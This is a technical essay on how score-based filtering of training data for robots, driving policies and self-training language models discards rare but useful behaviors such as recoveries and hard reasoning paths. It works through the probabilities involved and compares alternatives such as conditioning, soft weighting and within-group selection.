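If 1 in 200 trajectories contains a behavior, the chance that a dataset has no examples of it is 0.7% for 1,000 trajectories and 61% for 100. Suppose a filter keeps about a tenth of the 1,000, but trajectories with the behavior pass only 2% of the time instead of 10%. The chance that a given trajectory contains the behavior and passes is 1/200 × 0.02, or 1 in 10,000. The chance that none of the 1,000 does both is (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%.

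| Training data | Trajectories | Expected examples | Chance of no example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| Random tenth | 100 | 0.5 | 61% |
| Filtered tenth | About 100 | 0.1 | 90% |

The random tenth is a control of the same size as the filtered set. Having less data raises the chance of losing the behavior from 0.7% to 61%, and selection raises it further to 90%. To have a 95% chance of keeping at least one example, a developer needs to start with about 600 trajectories if they use no filter, 6,000 if they keep a random tenth, and 30,000 if they apply this filter.

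The calculation assumes that trajectories pass or fail independently, but a contributor filter keeps or drops all of a person's trajectories together. This makes a skill that only one contributor has especially easy to lose. If all five examples come from one person, a filter that keeps a tenth of contributors loses all five 90% of the time, even if that person is as likely to pass as anyone else. If they come from five different people, the chance of losing all five is 59%.

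### Why hard situations lower scores

Even well-handled emergencies can have a low pass rate, because handling them takes time. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the cutoff keeps the top 10%. An emergency that lowers scores by 15 points reduces the pass rate to about 2%, even if nobody could have handled it better.

Contributors who face more hard cases also look worse, like a surgeon who takes the riskiest patients. Suppose equally skilled cooks have 20 recordings each, and one faces such an emergency in a fifth of episodes. That cook's average falls by only 3 points, but the chance of ranking in the top tenth falls from 10% to about 2.5%, so the filter will probably remove the cook with the most practice in emergencies. Exchange Values don't solve this, because they compare team scores without adjusting for what each team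 faced.

Recoveries are also at a disadvantage because they usually follow a mistake. *FailPatch* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to review a robot's recorded attempts, and counts a successful attempt as reliable only if the model finds no visible deviation along the way. It uses these labels to teach the robot when its behavior has become unreliable, not to choose which actions to copy. But a developer who filtered demonstrations by the same rule would remove every success that followed a visible deviation.

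Recoveries are also uncommon before any filtering. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found them in only 3.7% of episodes in a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations. The paper defines a recovery as a return to an earlier, familiar situation from which the robot can try again. This return may undo part of the task, so a filter that scores each step by progress would tend to discard it.

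Undoing progress can still raise a robot's success rate if it lets the robot try again. If each attempt succeeds half the time and the robot can retry after 80% of failures, it will succeed 83% of the time overall. Hu and colleagues had operators take over when a robot was about to fail, bring it back to a familiar position and complete the step. With five hours of data that included these interventions, their policy hung a shirt on a hanger in 78% of trials. An earlier system trained on 89 hours of expert demonstrations reached 75% on a similar task, though the two systems also differed in design.

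### Hard problems in repeated self-training

The clearest measurements of this kind of loss come from language models. In *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) first trained four models on the solutions supplied with 10,000 mathematics problems. The problems came from GSM8K, AQuA and MATH. MATH grades its problems from level 1 (easiest) to level 5. In three further rounds, the researchers sampled eight solutions to each problem, kept the correct ones and trained the original model on them.

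Easy problems dominate the data, as in Chaudhry's puzzle experiment. A problem that the model solves in 90% of attempts yields about seven solutions per round, while one that it solves in 5% of attempts has a 66% chance of yielding none. The models' own data contained a smaller share of hard MATH problems than the original collection, and its solutions were shorter and more predictable. Ding and colleagues call this loss of low-probability material "tail narrowing."

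They tried two main repairs for problems that a model solved less than half the time. They sampled more solutions, up to 64 per problem, or gave the model hints. In the most successful version, they gave it the first steps of a reference solution after failed attempts and let it finish. The table shows the share of training problems with at least one correct solution under ordinary self-training, and the average accuracy on the three collections' test problems.

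| Model | Problems solved in ordinary self-training | Accuracy with original solutions | Ordinary self-training | Up to 64 samples | Partial hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 52.6% | 21.0% | 21.5% | 23.7% | 25.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.9% | 28.3% | 25.2% | 28.2% | 31.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 68.6% | 37.3% | 36.9% | 38.2% | 41.6% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 79.8% | 50.0% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 55.0% |

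Extra sampling is the cleaner test because the models got no outside help. It raised accuracy by 1.3 to 3.0 points over ordinary self-training, although it also gave the models more solutions to learn from. Raising the limit to 128 samples brought in more problems but lowered the accuracy of Llama3 and DeepSeek-Math. Partial hints worked better and used less than half as many samples, but they gave the models information from the reference solutions.

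Good training data requires more than a correct solution to every problem. Llama2 produced correct solutions to 99.9% of the problems when it could see the whole reference solution, but its accuracy after training was 24.3%. With partial hints, it solved only 82% of the problems but reached 25.9% accuracy after training. Ding and colleagues found that models sometimes skipped steps when they could see the full solution, which would make those examples less useful for training.

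The damage also varied by model. Under ordinary self-training, Llama3 improved from 57.5% to 59.1% on GSM8K but fell from 15.0% to 11.7% on the harder MATH problems. Llama2 and DeepSeek-Math improved on both.

These results are from 2024, and newer models solve many of the same problems easily. Olmo 3 Think solves 93% of GSM8K problems on a single attempt, while the four models, which are about the same size, solved 33% to 69% after ordinary self-training. The same sampling imbalance can still arise on harder problems. But Song and colleagues' test with true answers suggests that a model doesn't always lose an ability when examples of it become scarce.

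### A theory of rare reasoning steps

*Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (Bu, Huang et al., 2025) explains mathematically how training on correct answers could eliminate rare reasoning. The paper treats reasoning as a Markov chain, in which the probability of each step depends only on the step before it. A reasoning path is easy if the original model often takes every step in it, and hard if at least one step is rare. Some questions can be solved only by a hard path.

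With enough training on one type of question, the probability of every hard path provably falls toward zero under RAFT, GRPO and other methods, provided that training includes no penalty for moving away from the original model. Where an easy path and a hard path diverge, the easy step gets a larger boost because the model takes it more often and it leads to correct answers more often. The gap between the two steps grows with each update.

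This is consistent with the earlier point that keeping every correct response preserves the proportions of the correct methods, because that point applies to a single prompt. In Bu and colleagues' analysis, the model's choice of path depends only on the type of question. In their simulation, the easy path solves 73% of questions of the main type, while the two most useful hard paths solve 13% each. By Bayes' rule, a single round of perfect imitation would therefore raise the ratio of easy to hard paths from 2.7:1 to about 15:1.

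The simulation compared RAFT with two ways of protecting hard paths. One discards samples of paths that the model already takes often, and the other adds a penalty for moving away from the original model.

| Training | Easy valid paths | Hard valid paths | Invalid paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 8.1% | 70.3% |
| RAFT | 95.2% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| Discarding common paths | 49.6% | 17.4% | 33.0% |
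| GRPO with the penalty | 46.5% | 16.3% | 37.3% |

Protecting the rare paths lowers accuracy on a single attempt. Based on these figures, the RAFT model would answer about 70% of questions correctly on one attempt, compared with 38% for the model trained without the common paths. With 16 attempts, the RAFT model would reach about 77% and the other model about 93%. The rare paths are therefore worth protecting mainly if the user can make several attempts and recognize a correct answer.

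Bu and colleagues caution that their results may not apply directly to large language models. The simulation has only eight possible reasoning states, and the theory assumes that rarer paths solve fewer questions. If a rare method worked every time, a correctness filter would not remove it.

### Robots trained without recoveries

No robot or driving experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate the effect of a quality filter on rare behavior. Several compare training with and without recoveries, which gives an idea of how much performance could drop if a filter removed them.

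Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closest to a removal test in *SimRetract*. They trained a robot arm in simulation to take over a retractor, an instrument that holds tissue aside, from a surgeon's hand. The training data contained 500 complete demonstrations and 1,000 recoveries from small random displacements. They then tested the policy with a real arm and a model abdomen.

| Training data | Secured the retractor | Also kept the tissue in place |
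|---|---|---|
| 500 demonstrations and 1,000 recoveries | 90% | 78% |
| 500 demonstrations only | 78% | 34% |
| 250 demonstrations and 500 recoveries | 58% | 18% |

All three policies had the same number of training steps and 50 trials. Removing the recoveries greatly reduced success, but it also removed two-thirds of the episodes, which may explain part of the drop. The policy in the last row had recoveries and more episodes than the policy without recoveries, but it did worse, probably because its data covered only half as many positions of the instrument. A random set of 500 episodes from the full data would have been a better control. Recoveries also made up most of this dataset, so the test can't show how a filter affects behavior that is rare in the data.

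*EgoRecovery* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that more ordinary data can't replace recoveries. Robots attempted four tabletop tasks, starting either normally or from a failure, such as a misplaced object. Policies trained on 50 successful robot demonstrations per task succeeded in 37.5% of attempts from normal starts and none from failures. Adding 300 successful demonstrations by people raised the success rate to 45% for normal starts, but it stayed at zero for failures. Adding 50 robot recoveries instead raised the success rate for failures to 52.5%. The test failures were similar to those in the recovery data, so the policies may not have learned to handle other kinds.

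Standard tests can miss this weakness almost entirely. In *LIBERO-RECOVER*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,178 situations in which robot policies had failed at simulated tasks but could still have recovered. The policy OpenVLA-OFT averaged 97% on the standard tasks and 23% from these situations. Adding recoveries by human operators to its training data raised its average after failures to 25% and lowered its standard average by half a point. A developer who looked only at the standard score would have rejected the data that improved recovery, though that improvement was also small.

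Recovery data can also do harm if a policy copies all of it. In *RePO-VLA*, Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to fold towels. It succeeded in 40% of trials when trained only on successful demonstrations. When they added complete recordings of failures followed by recoveries, success fell to zero, perhaps because the robot learned the mistakes along with the corrections. Cutting the mistakes out of the recordings brought the success rate back to 40%. Each result comes from only ten trials, but the drop shows why a filter that rejects these recordings could improve ordinary performance.

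### Dangerous situations in driving

Ordinary situations also dominate driving data. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) notes that collisions and near misses are extremely rare in recorded driving, and that standard benchmarks often include too few of them. Developers can simulate dangerous scenes and train on those.

*CriticalScenes* (2026) reports tests of this approach on two driving systems, SparseDrive and UniAD. In both cases, average agreement with recorded driving was a poor guide to safety. Training on generated scenes cut SparseDrive's collision rate in 2,000 simulated runs from 52.7% to 28.2%, even though its planned paths moved further from the recorded ones. UniAD's planned paths came much closer to the recorded ones, but its collision rate fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%.

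The choice of rare examples matters too. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), adding recovery data lowered SparseDrive's collision rate from 28.0% to 23.8%. Scenes generated to target the system's weaknesses lowered it to 12.2%. Both driving studies add data instead of filtering it, so they show that dangerous scenes are useful but don't measure how many a cutoff would remove.

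### Dangerous acts and scarce examples

Filters also remove rare behavior that nobody should copy. If 1 in 200 trajectories shows a driver running a red light, and those trajectories pass the filter at a rate of 2% instead of 10%, there is the same 90% chance that the filtered data contain no example of it. A policy cloned from the unfiltered data would run a red light about 50 times in 10,000 episodes if it copied the act at the original rate. After a filter removes a dangerous act, the policy usually still has safer examples for the same situation, but it has no good example to learn from if the filter removes the only good response to an emergency.

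Demo-SCORE, the filter designed by Chen and colleagues, averages the predicted chance of success over a whole demonstration. It could therefore remove a skilled recovery if most of the recording shows situations in which the robot usually fails.

Another reply to the worry about filtering is that some good behaviors may be too rare to learn even from the full dataset. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) cites Liu and Feng's term for this problem in driving, the "curse of rarity". More exposure may not be enough either. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026), even after extended training, a simulated car that learned by trial and error still hit pedestrians who emerged from behind obstacles.

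Some policies also recover when their data contains no recovery demonstrations. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes one that sometimes returned a simulated car to the road after large deviations. There was no other traffic, so steering back toward the road may have been enough. Responding to another driver's mistake could require behavior that ordinary driving never includes.

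How much a filter matters therefore depends on the size of the dataset. Suppose a policy needs about 50 examples of a behavior, the number of robot recoveries per task in Ge and colleagues' study. If the behavior appears in 1 in 200 trajectories, the full dataset needs 10,000 trajectories to contain 50 examples. With the 2% pass rate, it needs 500,000 for 50 to remain after filtering. Below 10,000, the behavior is probably too scarce to learn with or without the filter, and above 500,000, enough examples remain either way. Between those sizes, the policy has enough examples only if the data are not filtered.

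## Ways to use quality scores without discarding diversity

Developers can use quality scores without dropping the data that falls below a cutoff. Gammelli and colleagues describe filtering, weighting and conditioning as three variants of behavior cloning. Filtering changes which examples the policy learns from, weighting changes how much each example counts, and conditioning gives the policy the score as an extra input. Developers can also apply a cutoff separately within each group, or collect more data where good examples are scarce.

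### Conditioning on the score

In return conditioning, the policy trains on every trajectory. At each step, its input includes the return, which is the total reward earned over the rest of that trajectory, so it learns which actions tend to accompany which returns. When using the policy, the developer sets this input to a high value.

Training on all the recordings with a quality score as an extra input does not automatically restore variety. If the input only records whether the contributor passed the cutoff, then by Bayes' rule, a perfectly trained policy with that input set to "passed" will choose actions with the same probabilities as a clone of the filtered data. But the network has also learned from the rejected recordings, so the developer can still get other behavior by changing the input.

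Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) compared the two approaches in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, using recorded data from three simulated walking robots. The filtered clone was trained on the top 10% of trajectories, and its results come from an earlier study. The table gives average scores on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level.

| Source of the data | Filtered cloning | Return conditioning | Weighted and regularized version |
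|---|---|---|---|
| A mediocre policy | 58.1 | 48.7 | 59.6 |
| The training history of a mediocre policy | 59.7 | 47.1 | 67.0 |
| A mediocre policy and an expert, mixed | 104.3 | 98.1 | 102.9 |
| Average | 74.0 | 64.6 | 76.5 |

Return conditioning did worse than filtered cloning mainly because of one robot, the half-cheetah. Without that robot, filtered cloning averages 81.7 and return conditioning averages 80.4. Nguyen and colleagues always requested an expert's return, which was often higher than any in the data, and the policy's performance could collapse when the requested return was unlike those in its training.

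Their remedy, the regularizer in the table, takes the top 5% of trajectories, raises their stated returns to at least the highest in the dataset, and trains the policy to still take the recorded actions. The policy learns to respond to an impossibly high requested return with the best behavior it knows. On the mediocre half-cheetah data, the full method raised the score from 16.2 to 42.2. These tests measured reward, so they do not show whether the policies kept more ways of acting.

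### Advantage-conditioned robots

Returns penalize anyone who starts from a bad position. The advantage of an action corrects for this by comparing it with what usually happens in the same situation:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the expected return from that situation, averaged over actions. Suppose cooks in a blocked doorway earn 40 points on average, but those who step aside earn 55. A cutoff at 100 points would reject all of these cooks, even though stepping aside has an advantage of +15. Using advantages can therefore keep good responses to hard situations in the data, if there are enough examples to estimate V(s).

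*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto et al., 2025) used this idea to train robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The training data included demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections, with the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" added to the policy's input. Human corrections were always labeled positive, regardless of the value estimate. At deployment, the policy received the positive label.

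The developer can also strengthen the request:

π_new(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) × [π(a | s, positive) / π(a | s)]^w

With w = 1, this is the policy's behavior when it receives the positive label. A larger w favors high-scoring actions more strongly. In the earlier example with onions and dishes, if "positive" means passing the cutoff, raising w from 1 to 2 cuts the probability of fetching a dish from 14% to 5%. Amin and colleagues use w = 1 by default and note that high values can make a robot's movements too aggressive.

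After two rounds of training, each with 600 new attempts, the policy folded a T-shirt with the collar facing up 97% of the time, from a starting position where the earlier policy often failed. On a broader laundry task, a policy trained with advantage conditioning completed far more items per hour than one trained with soft weighting on the same data. The main experiments did not include a policy cloned from filtered data or measure diversity.

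Conditioning can also separate good and bad parts of the same recording. *ALIGN* (2026) trains robots to stack bowls and hang keys, using 100 ordinary recordings and 100 containing mistakes and retries for each task. The labels can mark a mistake as low quality and the recovery after it as high quality, whereas a trajectory filter must keep or drop both. This could help in cases like the earlier towel-folding experiment, where training on complete recordings of failures and recoveries did harm.

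### What the policy can be asked for

A single quality score may not describe the behavior a user wants. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) had people compare recordings on separate qualities, such as speed or carefulness, and gave the policy a score for each. In one simulated task, the robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg. The 200 demonstrations used both pegs, but all the fast ones used the left. The researchers then changed the goal to the left peg without retraining.

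| Training method | Success on the right peg | Success on the left peg |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the demonstrations | 73% | 27% |
| Cloning the demonstrations and successful attempts | 92% | 0% |
| Soft weighting | 90% | 9% |
| Advantage conditioning | 89% | 9% |
| Conditioning on one overall preference | 89% | 97% |
| Conditioning on separate scores for speed and peg | 100% | 100% |

The second method, which Torne and colleagues call filtered cloning, kept every demonstration but added only the robot's own attempts that put the nut on the right-hand peg. This was enough to eliminate left-peg placements, even though the data still included every left-peg demonstration.

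The left-peg test put the first three policies at a disadvantage because they had no input that could request a peg. The advantage-conditioned policy did have an extra input, but that input described progress toward the right peg. Conditioning on one overall preference worked, presumably because a low score usually meant the left peg. With separate scores, the robot also reached the right peg in 253 steps, compared with 348 for a policy cloned from the demonstrations, even though its training data included no fast right-peg demonstrations.

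The same study is one of the few to directly compare advantage conditioning with something close to filtering. In a task that required placing two objects in order, advantage conditioning succeeded 17% of the time and the filtered clone 9%, with standard errors of 5 to 6 percentage points. The filtered clone did slightly better on the right peg. These results do not clearly favor either method.

### Soft weights

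Instead of dropping low-scoring examples, soft weighting makes them count less. A common version weights the cloning loss by the exponential of the advantage:

L(θ) = − Σ exp(A(s, a) / β) log π_θ(a | s)

The temperature β sets how strongly training favors high scores. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) also describes a hard version that keeps only actions with a positive advantage. The table shows how much three examples would count under each rule.

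| Advantage | Equal weights | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | Positive advantages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 33% | 9% | 0.03% | 0% |
| 0 | 33% | 24% | 1.8% | 0% |
| 1 | 33% | 67% | 98.2% | 100% |

Soft weighting is close to ordinary cloning at a high temperature, but at a low one it behaves like a cutoff and can be even stricter. With β = 0.01, an example with an advantage of 1 gets about 22,000 times the weight of one with an advantage of 0.9, even though a cutoff at zero would keep both. A low temperature can therefore remove good alternatives because of tiny differences in score.

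In the earlier example with five emergencies in 1,000 trajectories, keeping only the top 10% raises the average score in the training data by about 35 points but will probably remove all five emergencies. Weighting by exp(score / 20), a moderate temperature, raises the average by only 20 points but keeps all five, though their share of the total weight falls from 0.5% to 0.24%. Five examples at reduced weight may still be too few to learn from.

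Soft weights outperformed filters in several experiments. In tests with a simulated robotic hand, *AWLS* adjusted an already trained policy with soft weights and reached 62.2% success, compared with 55.2% for plain cloning. Keeping only the top half of demonstrations also helped, but less. The gain from soft weights disappeared when the researchers shuffled the weights among the examples, so it depended on which examples received more weight. *Generate, Track, Improve* (2026) reports that filtered cloning trailed advantage weighting by 5 to 10 percentage points in training a humanoid robot to move over varied terrain.

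Nguyen and colleagues found that weighting could also reduce performance. Return conditioning alone averaged 64.6, but adding soft weights lowered this to 61.7, and training on the top 10% to 56.5. With the regularizer, the averages were 73.1 without selection, 76.5 with soft weights and 71.8 with the top 10%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the regularizer, which prevented the collapse when high returns were requested, and soft weights helped only when combined with it.

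Soft weights can also reduce the influence of poor data too little. In *STEAM* (2026), a towel-folding robot succeeded 33.3% of the time with plain cloning, 73.3% with exponential weights, and more often still with advantage conditioning. *STEAM* attributes the gap between the last two methods to advantages that could only range from −1 to 1, which left too much weight on frames where the robot had stalled or gone backward.

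For example, if 80% of frames score −1 and the rest score 1, the bad frames still get 35% of the total weight at a temperature of β = 1, but only 0.1% at β = 0.25. A lower temperature could therefore solve this problem, but it risks discarding useful variety along with the bad frames.

These robot studies suggest that conditioning works better than soft weighting, which works better than filtering. But the comparisons come from different robots and tasks, and Torne and colleagues' direct test does not confirm the ranking. Soft weighting also favors the same behaviors that filtering does. If a developer repeats it on each new policy's output, small differences in weight compound, as they do in Ferbach and colleagues' model.

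### Selection within groups

Another option is to apply the cutoff within each group, so that people are ranked only against others in it. In the earlier example with an easy and a difficult kitchen, keeping the best half from each would leave both kitchens in the data and still remove the weaker work.

Comparing contributors only with others who follow the same convention corrects for the advantage of belonging to the majority, because everyone who follows the same convention faces the same mix of partners if pairs form at random. In the 80–20 example, a minority cook of average skill had an Exchange Value of −3.8. A minority cook whose skill adds 2 points to any team would have an Exchange Value of about −1.8, so a cutoff at zero would drop them even though they are 2 points above the average for their convention.

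This lowers the average score. The three-style example gave only pass rates, so suppose scores within each style follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20, and the cutoff is 100. The pass rates then imply averages of about 110 for style A and 83 for style B. Suppose style C averages 50, so almost nobody passes.

| Selection | A | B | C | Effective styles | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
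| Everyone | 60 | 30 | 10 | 2.45 | 96 |
| One cutoff for all | 42 | 6 | 0 | 1.46 | 119 |
| Best 48% of each style | 29 | 14 | 5 | 2.45 | 113 |
| Best 53% of A and B only | 32 | 16 | 0 | 1.89 | 116 |

All three filters keep 48 people. Selecting within each style preserves the original mix of styles and about 70% of the improvement in average score. If style C never works with any reasonable partner, its five contributors are making mistakes, and the last row is the better choice. If C handles a rare emergency, the developer can keep it by accepting an average score about 3 points lower.

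The separate cutoffs for each prompt described earlier work the same way, and they need a minimum standard to avoid keeping wrong answers. Small groups have a similar weakness. If only one cook walks counterclockwise, that cook is automatically the best in the group, however poor the work.

### A minimum distance between examples

If the data has no named groups, a developer can require the retained examples to differ from each other. Suppose the developer wants three of these five recordings and goes through them from highest score to lowest, skipping any that are too similar to one already chosen. The distance between two recordings ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

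| Recording | Score | Distance from the first recording |
|---|---|---|
| Clockwise | 100 | – |
| Nearly the same clockwise route | 98 | 0.1 |
| Clockwise, using another pot | 95 | 0.3 |
| Counterclockwise | 80 | 0.8 |
| Blocks the doorway | 40 | 0.9 |

With no distance rule, the developer keeps the three clockwise recordings. With a minimum distance of 0.2, the developer replaces the near-copy with the counterclockwise recording, and the average score falls from 98 to 92. A minimum of 0.5 also excludes the second-pot recording. If the last two recordings are far enough apart, the doorway-blocking one replaces it, and the average falls to 73.

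Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, found a similar pattern in a different use of diversity. Their system infers a partner's abilities, such as chopping or carrying plates, by simulating partners with different abilities and comparing the simulations with recorded play. Because people with the same abilities may play differently, one version compares the recording with up to 50 varied simulations for each set of abilities.

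On 225 Overcooked recordings from 15 people, the varied simulations reduced the share of abilities the system got wrong from 46–75% to 27–39%, depending on the type of partner. A moderate diversity requirement worked best, since a weak one missed some of the ways people played and a strict one removed informative simulations. The researchers selected simulations for inference, so the result supports testing several diversity requirements when choosing training data but does not show which one to use.

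Distance rules also work best when quality is already high. In Sirigiri and colleagues' tests with a square nut, larger diverse subsets slightly but consistently outperformed random ones when all the demonstrators were skilled. When the demonstrators' skill was mixed, the results overlapped. On three of four real-robot tasks, the diverse subset also beat the full dataset. The researchers suggest selecting for both diversity and quality, for instance by removing very poor demonstrations first.

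### More samples for hard prompts

The methods so far start with a fixed set of examples, but a language model can generate more, so developers can offset the dominance of easy prompts. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sets the number of samples for each prompt based on how often the model answers correctly and how strongly the correct answers would change the model.

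The aim is to make each training update less noisy for the same total number of samples. In a simplified version of the calculation, let pᵢ be the chance of a correct response to prompt i and Gᵢ the typical size of the change from one correct response. With nᵢ samples, the noise from that prompt is about Gᵢ² / (nᵢpᵢ). The total is smallest when

nᵢ ∝ Gᵢ / √pᵢ

Suppose a developer has 32 samples for two prompts with equal G, and the model answers one prompt correctly 81% of the time and the other 9%.

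| Measure | Equal samples | Noise-based allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Samples for the easy and hard prompt | 16 and 16 | 8 and 24 |
| Expected correct responses | 13.0 and 1.4 | 6.5 and 2.2 |
| Chance of no correct response to the hard prompt | 22% | 10% |

The easy prompt still supplies more correct responses, but the ratio falls from 9:1 to 3:1. Yao and colleagues also average the changes within each prompt before combining them, so a prompt with many correct responses does not count more than one with a few. Their method trained models two to four times as fast as ordinary rejection sampling and to higher accuracy. It also improved GRPO.

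More sampling can't help if the model never finds a correct response. Guided sampling can help it find one, as in Ding and colleagues' experiments with partial hints, but too much help may produce bad reasoning. In Yao and colleagues' preliminary experiments, models that saw the answer often reached it through faulty reasoning.

Developers can preserve the variety of methods by keeping the best response for each method. If they keep only the top response to each prompt, extra samples don't protect that variety, as the earlier example with algebra and diagrams showed.

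### Which method addresses which cost

| Method | Variety of successful behavior | Cooperation with unfamiliar partners | Rare behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | Keeps it available if the input can distinguish it | Helps if the input describes the partner | Keeps the examples, but may label them as poor |
| Soft weights | Reduces it gradually | Keeps some experience with weak partners | Keeps the examples at lower weight |
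| Selection within groups | Preserves known styles | Preserves known conventions | Protects them if each rare situation is a group |
| Minimum distance | Preserves differences that the measure detects | Helps if the measure includes the partner's actions | Helps if they look different, but may also keep errors |
| More samples for hard prompts | Has little direct effect | Does not address it | Provides more examples if the model can produce them |

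None of these methods is enough on its own to make a clone adapt to its partner. Selecting within conventions could keep examples of both sides of the corridor in the data, but an ordinary clone would still pick a side at random. To adapt, it would also need information about what its partner has been doing, and even a good description of the partner may not be enough. In simulated Overcooked games, Tisnikar and colleagues' system learned much of what its partners could do and assigned them fewer actions they couldn't perform. But its plan often still differed from theirs, because several plans worked equally well.

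Selection within groups also fails if the developer chooses the wrong groups. In the four-cook example, suppose A and D use one pot and B and C use the other. A developer who groups the cooks by pot and keeps the best in each group will select A and C and lose the only counterclockwise cook, just as with a single cutoff.

Developers who don't know which groups matter can add a random sample of the original data to whatever the filter keeps. A sample of 100 trajectories has a 99% chance of including a behavior that appears in 5% of the data, but will probably miss one that appears in 0.5%.
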